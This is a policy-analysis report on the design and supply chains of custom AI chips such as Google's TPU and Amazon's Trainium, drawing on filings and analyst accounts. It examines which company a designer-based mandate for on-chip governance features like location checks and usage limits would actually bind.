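# Custom AI chips with several designers, and who must build in governance features

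## How a custom AI chip is made and what a governance mandate would ask of it

A custom AI chip is a processor designed for one company's AI workloads, unlike a general product such as an Nvidia GPU. Engineers also call it an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit). The main customers are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres. Google has the TPU, Amazon has Trainium and Meta has MTIA.

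These companies rarely do all the work themselves. Typically the hyperscaler decides what the chip should do, a design partner such as Broadcom, Marvell or MediaTek does part of the engineering and often arranges the manufacture, and a foundry, nearly always TSMC in Taiwan, fabricates the chip. For years this split mattered mostly to investors, but it has begun to matter for policy because researchers and lawmakers want advanced AI chips to carry governance features. These are functions in or around a chip that let an outside party check or limit where or how it runs. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, is one example of this effort. A designer-based mandate makes the company that designs the chip, rather than the foundry, responsible for building in the features. This works well enough as long as only one company designs the chip.

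Custom chips are now a sizeable part of the world's AI hardware. Google alone accounted for 25.4% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Nvidia for 62.5%, according to estimates by the research institute Epoch AI reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google, and the chips they are betting*. The remaining 12.1% includes Amazon's custom Trainium chips as well as general products from AMD and Huawei, so by these estimates custom chips made up between a quarter and three-eighths of the total.

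Those percentages are based on H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates these in *AI Chip Sales* by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The counts are rough because companies seldom disclose their sales. Most of the 90% intervals span a factor of about two, and the Amazon estimates are the least certain. Epoch AI also leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips, of which there are far fewer.

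Nvidia still had over 66% of installed capacity, as opposed to new shipments, at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). But Google's share has probably risen since the spring. The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, while the world's quarterly additions take about nine months to double.

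### From specification to data centre

Suppose a cloud company wants its own accelerator for training and running language models. Its engineers start with the architecture, deciding how many arithmetic units the chip needs, which number formats it should handle, how much memory sits beside it, how fast it must exchange data with neighbouring chips and how much power it may draw. They then hand on these decisions as a specification.

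Much of a chip's specification is guesswork about the future. *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy* (Patel, Cozma and Wong, 2023) puts the time from development to large-scale deployment at about four years, and points out that Google could not have designed its TPUv4 with large language models in mind. The specification stage is also the cheapest time to ask for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its secret keys and checks its firmware before the firmware runs.

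Next, engineers write the chip's logic in a hardware description language. This code, called RTL (register-transfer level), describes how values move between the chip's storage cells at each tick of the clock. Other engineers simulate it, often for many months, because a mistake that survives into manufacture can require a new set of masks. Architecture and RTL together make up front-end design. A hyperscaler with an experienced chip team usually designs the arithmetic core itself, while a less experienced one may leave most of the RTL to its partner.

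Nobody designs the whole chip from scratch, though. High-speed links and memory interfaces come as ready-made blocks, called IP (intellectual property), which are a large part of what a design partner sells. The design company Alphawave Semi, for example, offers interfaces for high-bandwidth memory, Ethernet and PCI Express, as well as links between separate pieces of silicon in one package, according to its supplier profile on TSMC's website, *Alphawave Semi, Custom Silicon*. Some blocks arrive as RTL that the customer can read, and others as finished layout that the customer can place on its chip but cannot easily inspect. So even a company that writes all its own RTL ends up with circuits on its chip that somebody else designed.

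A synthesis tool then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Engineers check that signals will arrive in time for each clock tick, and they add circuits that will later let a test machine find defects. Either side may do this work, which falls between front-end and back-end design. The Korean design house ASICLAND, in its profile at TSMC, lists synthesis, timing analysis and test circuits under a joint heading for both.

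Back-end design converts the netlist into a physical layout. Engineers place billions of transistors on the die, route the wires between them through many layers of metal, and check the result against the foundry's manufacturing rules. Their output is a layout file, usually in GDSII format. Hyperscalers give this work to a partner more often than any other. It requires a large team with recent experience of the foundry's newest process, and a company that makes one chip every year or two struggles to keep such a team busy.

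At tape-out, the foundry receives the finished layout. Mask makers use it to write the photomasks, the stencils through which light prints each layer onto a silicon wafer. After that, adding a circuit requires changing masks, which adds cost and months of delay. The foundry makes what the layout describes. It can refuse an order, but it has no practical way to design a new security block into a customer's finished layout. TSMC is the foundry for nearly everyone, including all five hyperscalers surveyed in Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

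SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that the bare processor die needs. They ship it to TSMC, which joins the memory and processor in a single package. Outside packaging and test companies, known as OSATs, can also do some of this work. Test machines sort good parts from bad on the wafer and again after assembly.

Provisioning takes place during testing or assembly, when someone permanently writes keys, an identity and certain settings into the chip, for instance by burning microscopic fuses. The company that commissions the test usually arranges this, though a customer can insist on generating the keys itself. The step takes seconds per chip and gets little attention in accounts of chipmaking. It may matter more to a governance feature than all of back-end design, because a remote check on a chip is worthless if someone else has a copy of its key.

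The last steps are firmware and installation. The hyperscaler normally writes its accelerator's firmware, and the suppliers of bought-in blocks contribute parts of it. If the chip has a root of trust, it will run only firmware that carries a valid digital signature, so the holder of the signing key decides what runs. Technicians then mount the chips on boards and the boards in racks, generally in the hyperscaler's own buildings. Unlike a GPU, which passes to a buyer at this point, a custom chip may never have a buyer other than the company that commissioned it.

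In Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026), the analyst Stacy Rasgon says a company that starts a design now will wait three years for silicon. This roughly agrees with the four years in Patel and colleagues' account, which run to large-scale deployment. A law that required new circuits would therefore reach few chips in its first years unless the designs already included those circuits. If a chip were already near tape-out, a new requirement could realistically change only the package, the keys and the firmware.

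### Where the customer hands over the work

A customer can hand the remaining work to a partner at several points in this sequence. Alphawave Semi offers five such points, and the table follows its list.

| Handoff point | What the customer brings | What the partner does |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A description of what the chip must do | Writes the RTL, then synthesis, layout and manufacture |
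| RTL | The logic, as code | Synthesis, test circuits, layout and manufacture |
| Netlist | Gates and connections | Layout and manufacture |
| Finished layout (GDSII) | The file from which the masks come | Arranges fabrication, packaging and test |
| Production | A chip that is ready for volume manufacture | Runs production and supply |

This is a supplier's sales text, and real contracts are surely messier, but this range of services is common in the industry. In TSMC's *Global UniChip Corp*, the Taiwanese design house Global Unichip likewise advertises everything from "spec-in" work to packaging and manufacture.

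The partner's job is very different in the top and bottom rows. With a specification handoff, the partner's engineers write the logic and would have to build any governance circuit. With a layout handoff, the partner has designed nothing and could add such a circuit only by sending the customer back several steps. The press would call both companies the customer's "chip partner", so knowing that Broadcom or Alchip "worked on" a chip is almost no help in determining what either could have put into it.

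Bajarin (2026), in *Custom ASIC Is No Longer One Market*, makes much the same complaint on behalf of investors. He sorts Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek, Alchip and Global Unichip into five business models, which range from full responsibility for compute, packaging and networking to layout and production alone. He also expects hyperscalers to keep taking work back in-house wherever that lowers cost or improves control. The companies do not fully disclose who does what, so he relies partly on "supply-chain checks", and the exact boundaries are somewhat uncertain. The general picture is plausible, and it is awkward for a regulator because the division of labour may change from one generation of a chip to the next. A single chip can also involve more than one handoff. A modern accelerator can combine several pieces of silicon in one package, and the customer may give the compute die to one partner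 and the input-output die to another.

### Who buys the wafers

Who designs a chip and who deals with the factory are separate questions. Under turnkey supply, the design partner buys the wafers, packaging and testing, and sells finished chips to the customer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes Google's TPU this way, with Broadcom doing the physical design and placing the orders at TSMC. Google pays Broadcom, which pays TSMC, so Epoch can estimate Google's spending on TPUs from Broadcom's revenue disclosures.

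In the other arrangement, the customer contracts directly with the foundry. It pays for the masks and wafers, books the packaging and tests, and can hire a design partner for engineering work and licences to the partner's blocks. The industry calls this customer-owned tooling, after the masks. The attraction is saving on the partner's margin, which by Bajarin's figures ranges from the teens (in per cent) for companies at the back end to the mid-50s for those with the broadest role. In return, the customer takes on risks the partner would otherwise carry, such as wafers with too many defective chips or a shortage of packaging capacity. It also needs people who know how to run a semiconductor supply chain.

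This difference matters a great deal for a governance mandate. A turnkey partner sends the layout to the foundry, commissions the test stage where provisioning happens, and normally owns the chips until it sells them. In customer-run supply, the customer takes over all of this, even though the design work may be identical. If the law defined the designer as the company that deals with the foundry, two companies could transfer the legal duty between them by signing a new contract.

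### What a governance feature would do

The proposals fall roughly into checks on location, protection against tampering, and limits on use.

Location checks are the furthest along. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 proposal for international AI institutions, considers delay-based geolocation the best developed concept, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out the basic method. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and measures how long the response takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip at a distance of at most

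*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

from the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A response after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, or about 1,000 if the signal ran through optical fibre, where light is a third slower. Several servers in different places narrow the area further.

A cheating owner can delay the response to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is close to an approved place, but not that a slow or silent chip is in a forbidden one. It also depends on nobody copying the chip's key, because a computer in Singapore with a copy could respond on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen, and the measurement would not reveal the substitution.

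This explains the interest in tamper protection. The weaker form is tamper evidence, such as a seal or sensor that reveals that someone has opened the package. A stronger form, tamper response, wipes the keys or disables the chip when someone tries to open it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the most ambitious version, a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor". That processor could check claims about how the chip is used and, optionally, enforce a set of rules. Either the owner alone or a group of states could have the power to change those rules.

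Limits on use take several forms. Offline licensing, one of the four main mechanisms in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), lets a chip work only up to the amount that a signed licence allows, after which the owner must obtain another. A cap on the bandwidth between chips would leave each one useful by itself but make it hard to join thousands into a cluster for training a frontier model. Other proposals would count the operations a chip performs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) regards this as the most technically ambitious kind of monitoring, though it cites an analysis by the RAND research institute that found Nvidia's H100 already contains counters for operations, memory accesses and network traffic. Engineers could adapt these counters and add logic that stops the chip at a licensed maximum.

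How much of this would work against a determined owner is an open question. Chips are hard to secure against their owners, who have physical possession of them for years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates software-based delay checks as feasible in the near term, but says that strongly tamper-resistant hardware versions still need research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges" for on-chip verification in general.

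The features also enter the design flow at different stages. On a chip that already has a root of trust, a delay check may need little more than firmware and a securely stored key. A licence limit enforced in hardware needs logic, so it belongs in the RTL. An enclosure is part of the packaging. A separate secure processor beside the AI chip could be quicker to introduce than changes to the chip itself, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A statute that requires "a location feature" could therefore create work for different companies, depending on how the engineers chose to comply.

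### Why proposals speak of "the chip designer"

Much of the literature treats chip design as one company's job, probably because people have Nvidia in mind. Nvidia designs its GPUs, has TSMC manufacture them and sells them under its own name, so the company that could add a governance feature is also the one that sells the chip. Nvidia still ships most of the world's AI computing power, and a rule written for it would cover most chips, however the rule treated the rest.

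The small number of companies is also attractive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that governments can use supply-chain bottlenecks to get a mechanism into every new chip, whereas fitting one to existing chips requires finding those chips first. Design looks like such a bottleneck, and a better one than fabrication, because foundries do not choose what goes into a chip.

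Sources differ on which company counts as the "designer" of a custom chip. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the policy institute IAPS, says the photomasks are made from the physical layout "provided by the chip designer". Under turnkey supply, the design partner provides that layout, so a literal reading makes Broadcom the designer of the TPU. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components names Broadcom, Marvell and Alchip as partners, but credits the TPU to Google and Trainium to Amazon "because they are the designers". Neither text was meant to settle a legal definition, and both usages are reasonable for their purposes. But a statute that put a duty on the designer, with penalties attached, would have to specify which company that is when several share the design.

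## What the records show about Google's TPU

Google's TPU is a good test case because several companies involved with it have recently had to describe their dealings to shareholders, though they disclosed much more about money and delivery than about engineering. Securities filings and earnings calls are still the strongest evidence available, since a company that misleads investors in them can be taken to court. Google's technical papers are the next strongest, followed by the work of named analysts. Press reports based on unnamed sources are the weakest, and some of the most repeated claims about the TPU come from them.

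The records clearly show that Google designs the TPU's architecture. Google's engineers have described several generations of the chip in their own papers, beginning with the first in 2017, and Broadcom's filings treat the chips as Google's. The records are less clear about who writes the logic and who draws the layout.

### What Broadcom develops and sells

The main document is Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026), a short notice that US-listed companies file between their regular reports. On 6 April 2026, Broadcom disclosed in it a Long Term Agreement with Google to "develop and supply" future generations of Google's custom TPUs. It also disclosed a Supply Assurance Agreement to provide networking and other components for Google's next-generation AI racks "through up to 2031".

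The word "supply" means that Broadcom delivers chips and does not merely sell its engineers' time. This fits Epoch AI's account of turnkey supply. However, Broadcom does not mention a foundry in the filing, so its orders at TSMC remain an analyst's claim.

"Develop" is much vaguer, since it would be accurate for a handoff at the specification, the RTL or the netlist. The agreement would presumably show which one applies, but Broadcom filed the notice under "Other Events" without attaching the agreement or any other exhibit.

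Broadcom's filing states the 2031 date after describing the agreement on rack components. It gives no separate end date for the agreement to develop TPUs, which may well last as long. *Marvell Attaches Across Google’s TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B*, from the analyst firm Futurum, sums up the competition for Google's business as "Broadcom through 2031". Given how long a new TPU takes to develop, a law that took effect in 2027 could cover chips that Broadcom was already developing under this contract, or a later generation that Google had moved elsewhere.

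Broadcom now sells whole racks as well as chips. Medici List's *Broadcom Inc*, an automated summary of Broadcom's annual report filed in December 2025, lists racks among the company's products, along with network switches and modules. In its annual report, Broadcom also lists selling or leasing AI racks built on its accelerators, with alternative financing or deferred payment, among its business risks. A rack is a cabinet of working machines and network gear, so a company that delivers one is responsible for much more than a layout file.

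On Broadcom's December 2025 earnings call, an analyst asked chief executive Hock Tan about talk that large customers might take over the tooling of their own accelerators, which raises the possibility that Google could cut Broadcom out. Tan played this down, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*. He has an obvious interest in doing so, and Bajarin expects hyperscalers to keep taking work back.

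Journalists and analysts are inconsistent about who designs and builds Google's TPUs. Tom's Hardware calls the TPUs bound for the AI company Anthropic "Google-designed", while Verdict's *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic* calls them "Google-built". The advisory newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, says Broadcom designs them. A lawyer could therefore quote this coverage to argue either that Broadcom was the designer or that it was not.

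### MediaTek, Marvell and the next generations

According to press reports citing unnamed sources, MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, has a narrower job than Broadcom. Google reportedly leads the design of the core, which does the arithmetic, while MediaTek handles the input and output circuits and deals with TSMC. The analyst firm Futurum, a slightly better source because it is named, places MediaTek on "cost-optimized TPUs". This is consistent with the press reports but does not confirm that division of work.

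If the reports are right, MediaTek and Broadcom both stand between Google and TSMC, but their design roles differ. Epoch AI credits Broadcom with the physical design of the TPU, whereas MediaTek would be responsible for the circuits around a core that Google had designed. It remains unclear who would merge the two parts into a final layout. This matters because IAPS's explainer calls the company that provides the layout the "chip designer". If the input and output circuits are on a separate piece of silicon, TSMC would receive two layouts, possibly from two companies.

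Under the reported split, which company has to build a governance feature would also depend on the feature. A cap on the bandwidth between chips would most naturally go into the input and output circuits, so MediaTek's engineers would have to build it. Google would have to build a licence limit based on a count of operations, since that belongs in or near the core.

Marvell's involvement is better supported than MediaTek's. Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), dated 19 August, discloses a commercial agreement of 29 July to develop custom chips for Google. The agreement covers AI inference accelerators (chips for running trained models), storage controllers, network interface controllers, memory interface controllers and near-memory compute. Marvell says these products "attach to the TPU ecosystem". The inference accelerators might be TPUs under another name or separate chips that work alongside them.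 Marvell does not say which, and it names no TPU generation.

Marvell gave Google a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 58,970,907 Marvell shares at a fixed price of $206.58 each. A small part becomes available over the first year. The rest becomes available in 240 steps, one for every $500 million of revenue from the custom products, up to the end of Marvell's fiscal year 2033. All 240 steps would require $120 billion of purchases, but Google has discretion over them, so this figure is a maximum, not an order. Marvell counts purchases "by or on behalf of Google", so it expects to sell products to Google or to someone buying for it. The terms therefore identify Marvell as the seller, but they leave open who writes the logic and who pays TSMC, because Marvell attached the warrant to its filing but not the commercial agreement.

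Marvell issued Google a warrant to buy its shares, and buying them all would cost Google roughly $12.2 billion. *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon* (Hart, 2026) wrongly says that Google issued the warrant and presents the $12.2 billion as Google's commitment. The article also repeats a report that AMD and Google are working on hybrid designs, but given these errors, it is weak evidence for that claim. Other reports have linked Intel to TPU work, but neither Broadcom nor Marvell mentions Intel in these filings, so its role remains unconfirmed.

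Broadcom's and Marvell's filings confirm little about the eighth-generation TPU. Broadcom's agreement covers "future generations" without numbering them, and Marvell lists types of product rather than generations. It is reasonable to guess that Broadcom works on at least part of the eighth generation, since it was selling racks of the seventh, called Ironwood, only months before it announced the new agreement. The evidence that MediaTek has any share of the work comes from the press and analysts.

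### When the chips leave Google

In the arrangement described so far, Broadcom sells TPUs to Google, which puts them in its own data centres. But customers outside Google now use a great many TPUs too, and they get them in several ways that differ in the seller of record, meaning the company named as seller in the contract that transfers the hardware.

The oldest way for outsiders to use TPUs is to rent computing time through Google Cloud, while Google keeps the chips in its own racks. Tan named Apple, the AI company Cohere and the laboratory SSI as such users, according to the transcript of the December 2025 call at VectorShift. Anthropic is also a customer and has committed at least $114.5 billion to Google between April 2026 and July 2033, according to figures from its listing documents in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That money is presumably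 mostly for cloud capacity. These customers make little difference to a governance mandate, because Broadcom sells the chips to Google, which owns and runs them.

Google has also begun to sell the hardware. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google's cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, told investors on Alphabet's third-quarter call that sales of TPU systems had been "a meaningful contributor" to growth. Kurian described a system as hardware, system software and compilers, and he spoke of the customer "purchasing" it. Hart dates the first direct revenue from TPU hardware to the second quarter of 2026, which is plausible, but the same source got the Marvell warrant backwards. Google is the seller of record in these sales. Kurian's remarks do not identify the design partner that supplied the chips, so it is uncertain whether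 there was an earlier sale to Google from Broadcom or from another company.

Broadcom also sells TPU racks itself. On the December 2025 call, Tan said that Broadcom had received a $10 billion order in its third quarter "to sell the latest TPU Ironwood racks to Anthropic". Another order, for $11 billion, followed in the fourth quarter, with delivery in late 2026. Both figures appear in the extracts in Constellation Research's *Custom AI processors mean Broadcom printed money in Q4*. Together they equal about a third of the $63.9 billion in revenue that Broadcom reported for fiscal 2025. Tan counted Anthropic as Broadcom's fourth customer for custom accelerators, although it was Google that had commissioned the chip.

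For anyone drafting a mandate, the most important fact in the TPU record is probably that Google set the architecture of a chip and its design partner, Broadcom, then sold that chip in finished racks to a third company. According to its chief executive, Broadcom is the seller of record. Google must have agreed to the arrangement and is presumably paid for it, but Broadcom does not explain in its 8-K what Google receives or whether it ever owns the hardware.

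The arrangement has since grown. In the April 2026 filing, Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic would get access, "through Broadcom", to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, depending on Anthropic's continued commercial success. The figure measures the electricity the machines draw, and a large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. On the same day, Anthropic (2026) announced the deal as an agreement with both Google and Broadcom. Verdict reported that the capacity would come partly as Google Cloud services and partly as TPUs supplied through Broadcom. In March, Tan had told investors that Broadcom was off to a good start on a gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026.

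By the autumn, at least some of the sales had become leases. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its stock-market listing, came with 33 exhibits, including a chip lease. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement in those exhibits under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of cash. The notes can cover only the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom under an equipment lease, so Broadcom was leasing out the equipment at the time of that agreement. Much of the commercial detail is blacked out, including the price per pod of chips.

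Accounts of the lease's size differ. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* gives $125.2 billion for a five-year lease, while Tom's Hardware gives $161.2 billion, excluding interest, for more than one five-year lease. The larger figure may include a lease that Reuters did not count. By either figure, Anthropic has committed more money to TPUs through Broadcom than through Google's own contract, though the comparison is loose because racks and cloud services are not quite the same product. Reuters also reports that Anthropic should become Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027. The direct route through Broadcom is therefore a major part of the TPU business, and a rule that did not cover it would miss a very large number of chips.

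A lease also raises the question of who owns the racks. Under an ordinary lease it would be Broadcom. But Broadcom can bring in a financing partner, and in October 2026 it did something of the kind. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. The deal is worth $63 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays reporting by Fortune. On this account Broadcom is the seller of record, the buyer is a company created to hold the equipment, and Anthropic is the tenant. (The $63 billion may overlap with the lease figures above, so adding them up would be a mistake.)

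It is less clear who sold the chips in an earlier deal, made through a vehicle called AI Hardware XPV that issued $34.5 billion of notes. According to the capefearadvisors newsletter, Google sold them and Broadcom guaranteed part of the debt. The newsletter is the weaker kind of source, and its account seems at odds with Tan's description of racks that Broadcom sells to Anthropic. But the deals are separate, so Google may have been the seller in one and Broadcom in the other. The vehicle's sale contract would show who the seller was.

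Broadcom remains involved after delivery in both deals. If Anthropic stopped paying for the October equipment, Broadcom would have to cover any gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. For example, if $60 billion was outstanding, Broadcom's guarantee would be $43.5 billion. If the racks then sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would owe the remaining $13.5 billion. Broadcom has a more active role in the earlier deal. According to Epoch AI, it could take over the lease after a default or arrange for the racks to be sold.

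A default deserves more attention than it gets in discussions of location checks. Anthropic generally cannot walk away from the Broadcom leases, so the racks should normally stay where they are for years. A default is one of the few events that would send many TPUs to a new user, perhaps in a new place, and Broadcom would help find that user. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs would be harder to lease again than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer companies have software for them. This might limit where the TPUs go, but it might also make their owner less selective about who leases them.

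Even without a default, the buildings are no longer Google's. Under a plan Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct, outside partners supply the property and electricity and run the data centre, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Verdict places most of the new infrastructure in the United States. One company can therefore house the chips, another own them and a third use them, though none of the three designed them. When a TPU is in a Google building, by contrast, Google knows where it is and controls the network it would use to answer a location check.

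The seller is therefore a poor substitute for the designer in a statute. Two Ironwood chips with the same circuits could have different final sellers if Google sold one in a TPU system and Broadcom sold the other in a rack. The first seller varies less. The evidence about Broadcom's chips suggests that it is usually Broadcom, whether the buyer is Google, Anthropic or a finance company, though AI Hardware XPV is a doubtful case. A duty on the first seller would reach Broadcom fairly reliably, but it would be odd if the company that set the architecture had no duty. A duty on the final owner would be worse, because the final owner in the October deal is a company that holds the racks and the debt and probably has no chip engineers.

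### The division of work

In the table, "confirmed" means a company's filing, an executive on an earnings call or Google's own papers support the entry. "Reported" means the entry comes from analysts or the press. Google's sales of complete TPU systems are also confirmed, but they have no column because the supplier of the chips is unknown.

| Stage | TPUs supplied by Broadcom | TPUs attributed to MediaTek | Marvell's custom chips for Google |
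|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Google: confirmed | Google: reported | Unknown |
| Logic | Split between Google and Broadcom: unknown | Google for the core, MediaTek for input and output: reported | Unknown |
| Layout | Broadcom: reported | Unknown | Unknown |
| Foundry contract | Broadcom with TSMC: reported | MediaTek with TSMC: reported | Unknown |
| Sale | Broadcom to Google: confirmed. Broadcom to Anthropic, as racks: confirmed. Broadcom to a finance company: reported | Unknown | Marvell to Google, or to a buyer acting for it: confirmed |
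| Operation | Google, in its own data centres: confirmed. Anthropic, at sites run by others: reported | Unknown | Unknown |

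## What the records show about chips for Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI

Amazon reportedly buys most of its Trainium3 chips directly from TSMC, whereas Google generally leaves that to a design partner. Amazon also changes partners more readily than Google. The evidence comes mostly from analysts and the accounts of the companies Amazon hires, because Amazon rarely mentions those companies. In *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*, published on Amazon's website, Schultz writes that the company "designs chips from the ground up" and that its engineers work together from chip design to server deployment. He names no design partner, so a reader might conclude that Amazon needs outside help only with manufacturing.

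### What Amazon designs itself

Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs, a chip company it bought in 2015, develops Trainium. Annapurna did the front-end design of Trainium3, according to *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells supply-chain data to investors. Alchip, a design house in Taipei, did the back-end design and designed the package. Alchip therefore probably started from the RTL or the netlist, after Annapurna had settled the logic.

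Synopsys, rather than Amazon or Alchip, designed the circuits that carry all the traffic between neighbouring Trainium3 chips. Synopsys sells chip-design software and ready-made circuit blocks, including the one used here, called a SerDes. It combines the many parallel signals inside a chip into a single very fast stream for the wire, and separates them again at the other end. Each Trainium3 has 144 active lanes to neighbouring chips. At 64 gigabits per second each, they carry about 1.2 terabytes per second in each direction.

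Patel and colleagues do not specify whether Annapurna or Alchip held the Synopsys licence for Trainium3. More recently, Amazon signed its own agreement with Synopsys, reportedly worth over a billion dollars, which covers circuit blocks and design software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon and Synopsys ink multi-year billion-dollar deal in multi-year IP agreement*. A company that licenses its blocks from its design partner has a hard time leaving that partner. With its own licence, Amazon can use the same blocks with whichever design house it chooses for its next chip.

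Amazon's largest Trainium customer, Anthropic, also influences the specification. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon's AI Resurgence*, write that Anthropic is heavily involved in all Trainium design decisions and "essentially" uses Annapurna as a custom silicon partner. If so, Annapurna, which is Alchip's customer, is also something like a design partner to Anthropic. The comparison is a bit strained, since Anthropic's engineers presumably say what they need from the memory and the network but do not write RTL. Still, it shows that the first stage of design can be a joint effort too, and a statute that counted everyone who shaped the architecture would include a customer that did no circuit design.

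### Marvell, Alchip and the change of partner

Marvell was the main design partner on Trainium2. Patel and colleagues repeatedly write that Marvell "designed" that chip, but they use the same word for Annapurna's front-end work on Trainium3. For Marvell, they probably mean the layout and the package. It is unclear whether Marvell also wrote some of the logic.

SemiAnalysis reports that Marvell took far too long with the work and had trouble with the interposer, the thin layer of wiring that connects the processor dies to the memory inside a package. Alchip reportedly had to help produce one that worked. SemiAnalysis does not identify its sources, and Marvell might well give a different account. If this account is right, two competing companies contributed to the package of a chip that Amazon presents as its own.

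Amazon then had the two compete for Trainium3. Marvell's version put the input and output circuits on a separate small die, or chiplet. The winning design kept them on the same die as the arithmetic circuits, as on Trainium2. Trainium3 may still include a few of Marvell's interface blocks, but Patel and colleagues think the amount is not meaningful.

The competition makes it hard to draw a clean line between the company that designs a chip and the company that implements it. The number of pieces of silicon in a chip is an architectural decision, but here it depended on which back-end partner won. That number also affects where a governance feature could go. Under Marvell's proposal, a limit on the bandwidth between chips could have been placed on its own die.

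Alchip's accounts provide an independent check on this sequence. According to Quartr's *Alchip Technologies (3661) Q4 2024 earnings summary* (2026), "Customer A" accounted for 60% of Alchip's 2024 revenue of $1.62 billion, or about $970 million. The Taipei Times (2024) named Amazon as Alchip's biggest customer. In 2025 the biggest customer's share fell to 18% of $992 million, or about $180 million, based on figures in the Taipei Times (2026). If both percentages refer to the same customer, its spending with Alchip fell by roughly $790 million, while Alchip's sales to all other customers rose.

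Alchip explained that it had missed one product generation from its top customer and later regained the relationship, according to Quartr's *Alchip Technologies (3661) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. This is what one would expect if Marvell had Trainium2 and Alchip had the chips before and after it. Alchip does not name the customer, but strong circumstantial evidence points to Amazon. Amazon bought 557,325 new Alchip shares for about $75 million in May 2026. Alchip planned to increase production of 3-nanometre AI accelerators for a North American customer the following month, and Amazon's Trainium3 is a 3-nanometre chip.

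Amazon had also bought about $16.5 million of new Alchip shares in May 2024. Both stakes are small. Judging by Alchip's profit and earnings per share, the 2026 purchase was about 0.7% of the company, so it gives Amazon no control.

In the third quarter of 2025, design fees made up 30% to 40% of Alchip's $223 million in sales, so all its customers together paid at most about $90 million for design that quarter. One customer could hardly have paid $970 million in 2024 for design alone. Most of that money must have been for finished chips, which means that Alchip was supplying Amazon on a turnkey basis before Trainium2.

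### One chip with two buyers

Trainium3 had two tape-outs and has two sets of masks. Alchip owns one set, codenamed Anita, and buys the chip components from TSMC. Annapurna owns the other, Mariana, and buys the components itself. Patel and colleagues report that Alchip did a similar amount of design work on both. They expected Mariana to account for most of the volume and Alchip to earn less from it.

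Anita is turnkey supply, or close to it, and Mariana is customer-owned tooling. If a law bound whichever company orders the chip from the foundry, Alchip would have to build in the governance feature for Anita and Amazon would have to for Mariana, even though the same engineers at the same two companies did the same kind of work on both. Amazon could shift the duty by changing how many chips it ordered from each set.

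A rule that applied to the owner of the masks would split responsibility for Trainium3 in the same way, but one that applied to the front-end designer would make Annapurna responsible in both cases.

This account relies heavily on a single analysis from December 2025, and the proportions may have changed since then. Alchip's later statements are compatible with that analysis. Amazon made Trainium3 generally available in December 2025, but Alchip told investors to expect little production revenue in the first quarter of 2026. A major customer's chip entered mass production only in May, according to a company statement that TrendForce relayed from the Taiwanese press. The first Trainium3 chips may have come mainly from Annapurna's masks, with Alchip's following later, or Amazon may have needed few chips in the early months.

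Anita is still a significant project. In its first-quarter results, Alchip predicted "very strong" growth in revenue and profit from the third quarter of 2026, which it attributed to North American demand for 3-nanometre accelerators. Design fees for a chip already in production would not produce such growth.

### Why Amazon uses several partners

Price is the plainest reason. Patel and colleagues describe Amazon as pushing its suppliers hard on price, and they estimate that Trainium leaves much less profit to share than Broadcom's custom-chip projects do. Competition between Marvell and Alchip makes it easier for Amazon to demand low prices. Amazon also saves money by buying directly from TSMC.

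A second design house also protects a customer when the first has trouble. When Marvell struggled with the Trainium2 package, Amazon already had another company that knew its chips. A customer with only one partner would have had to wait, or find a replacement and explain the whole design to it.

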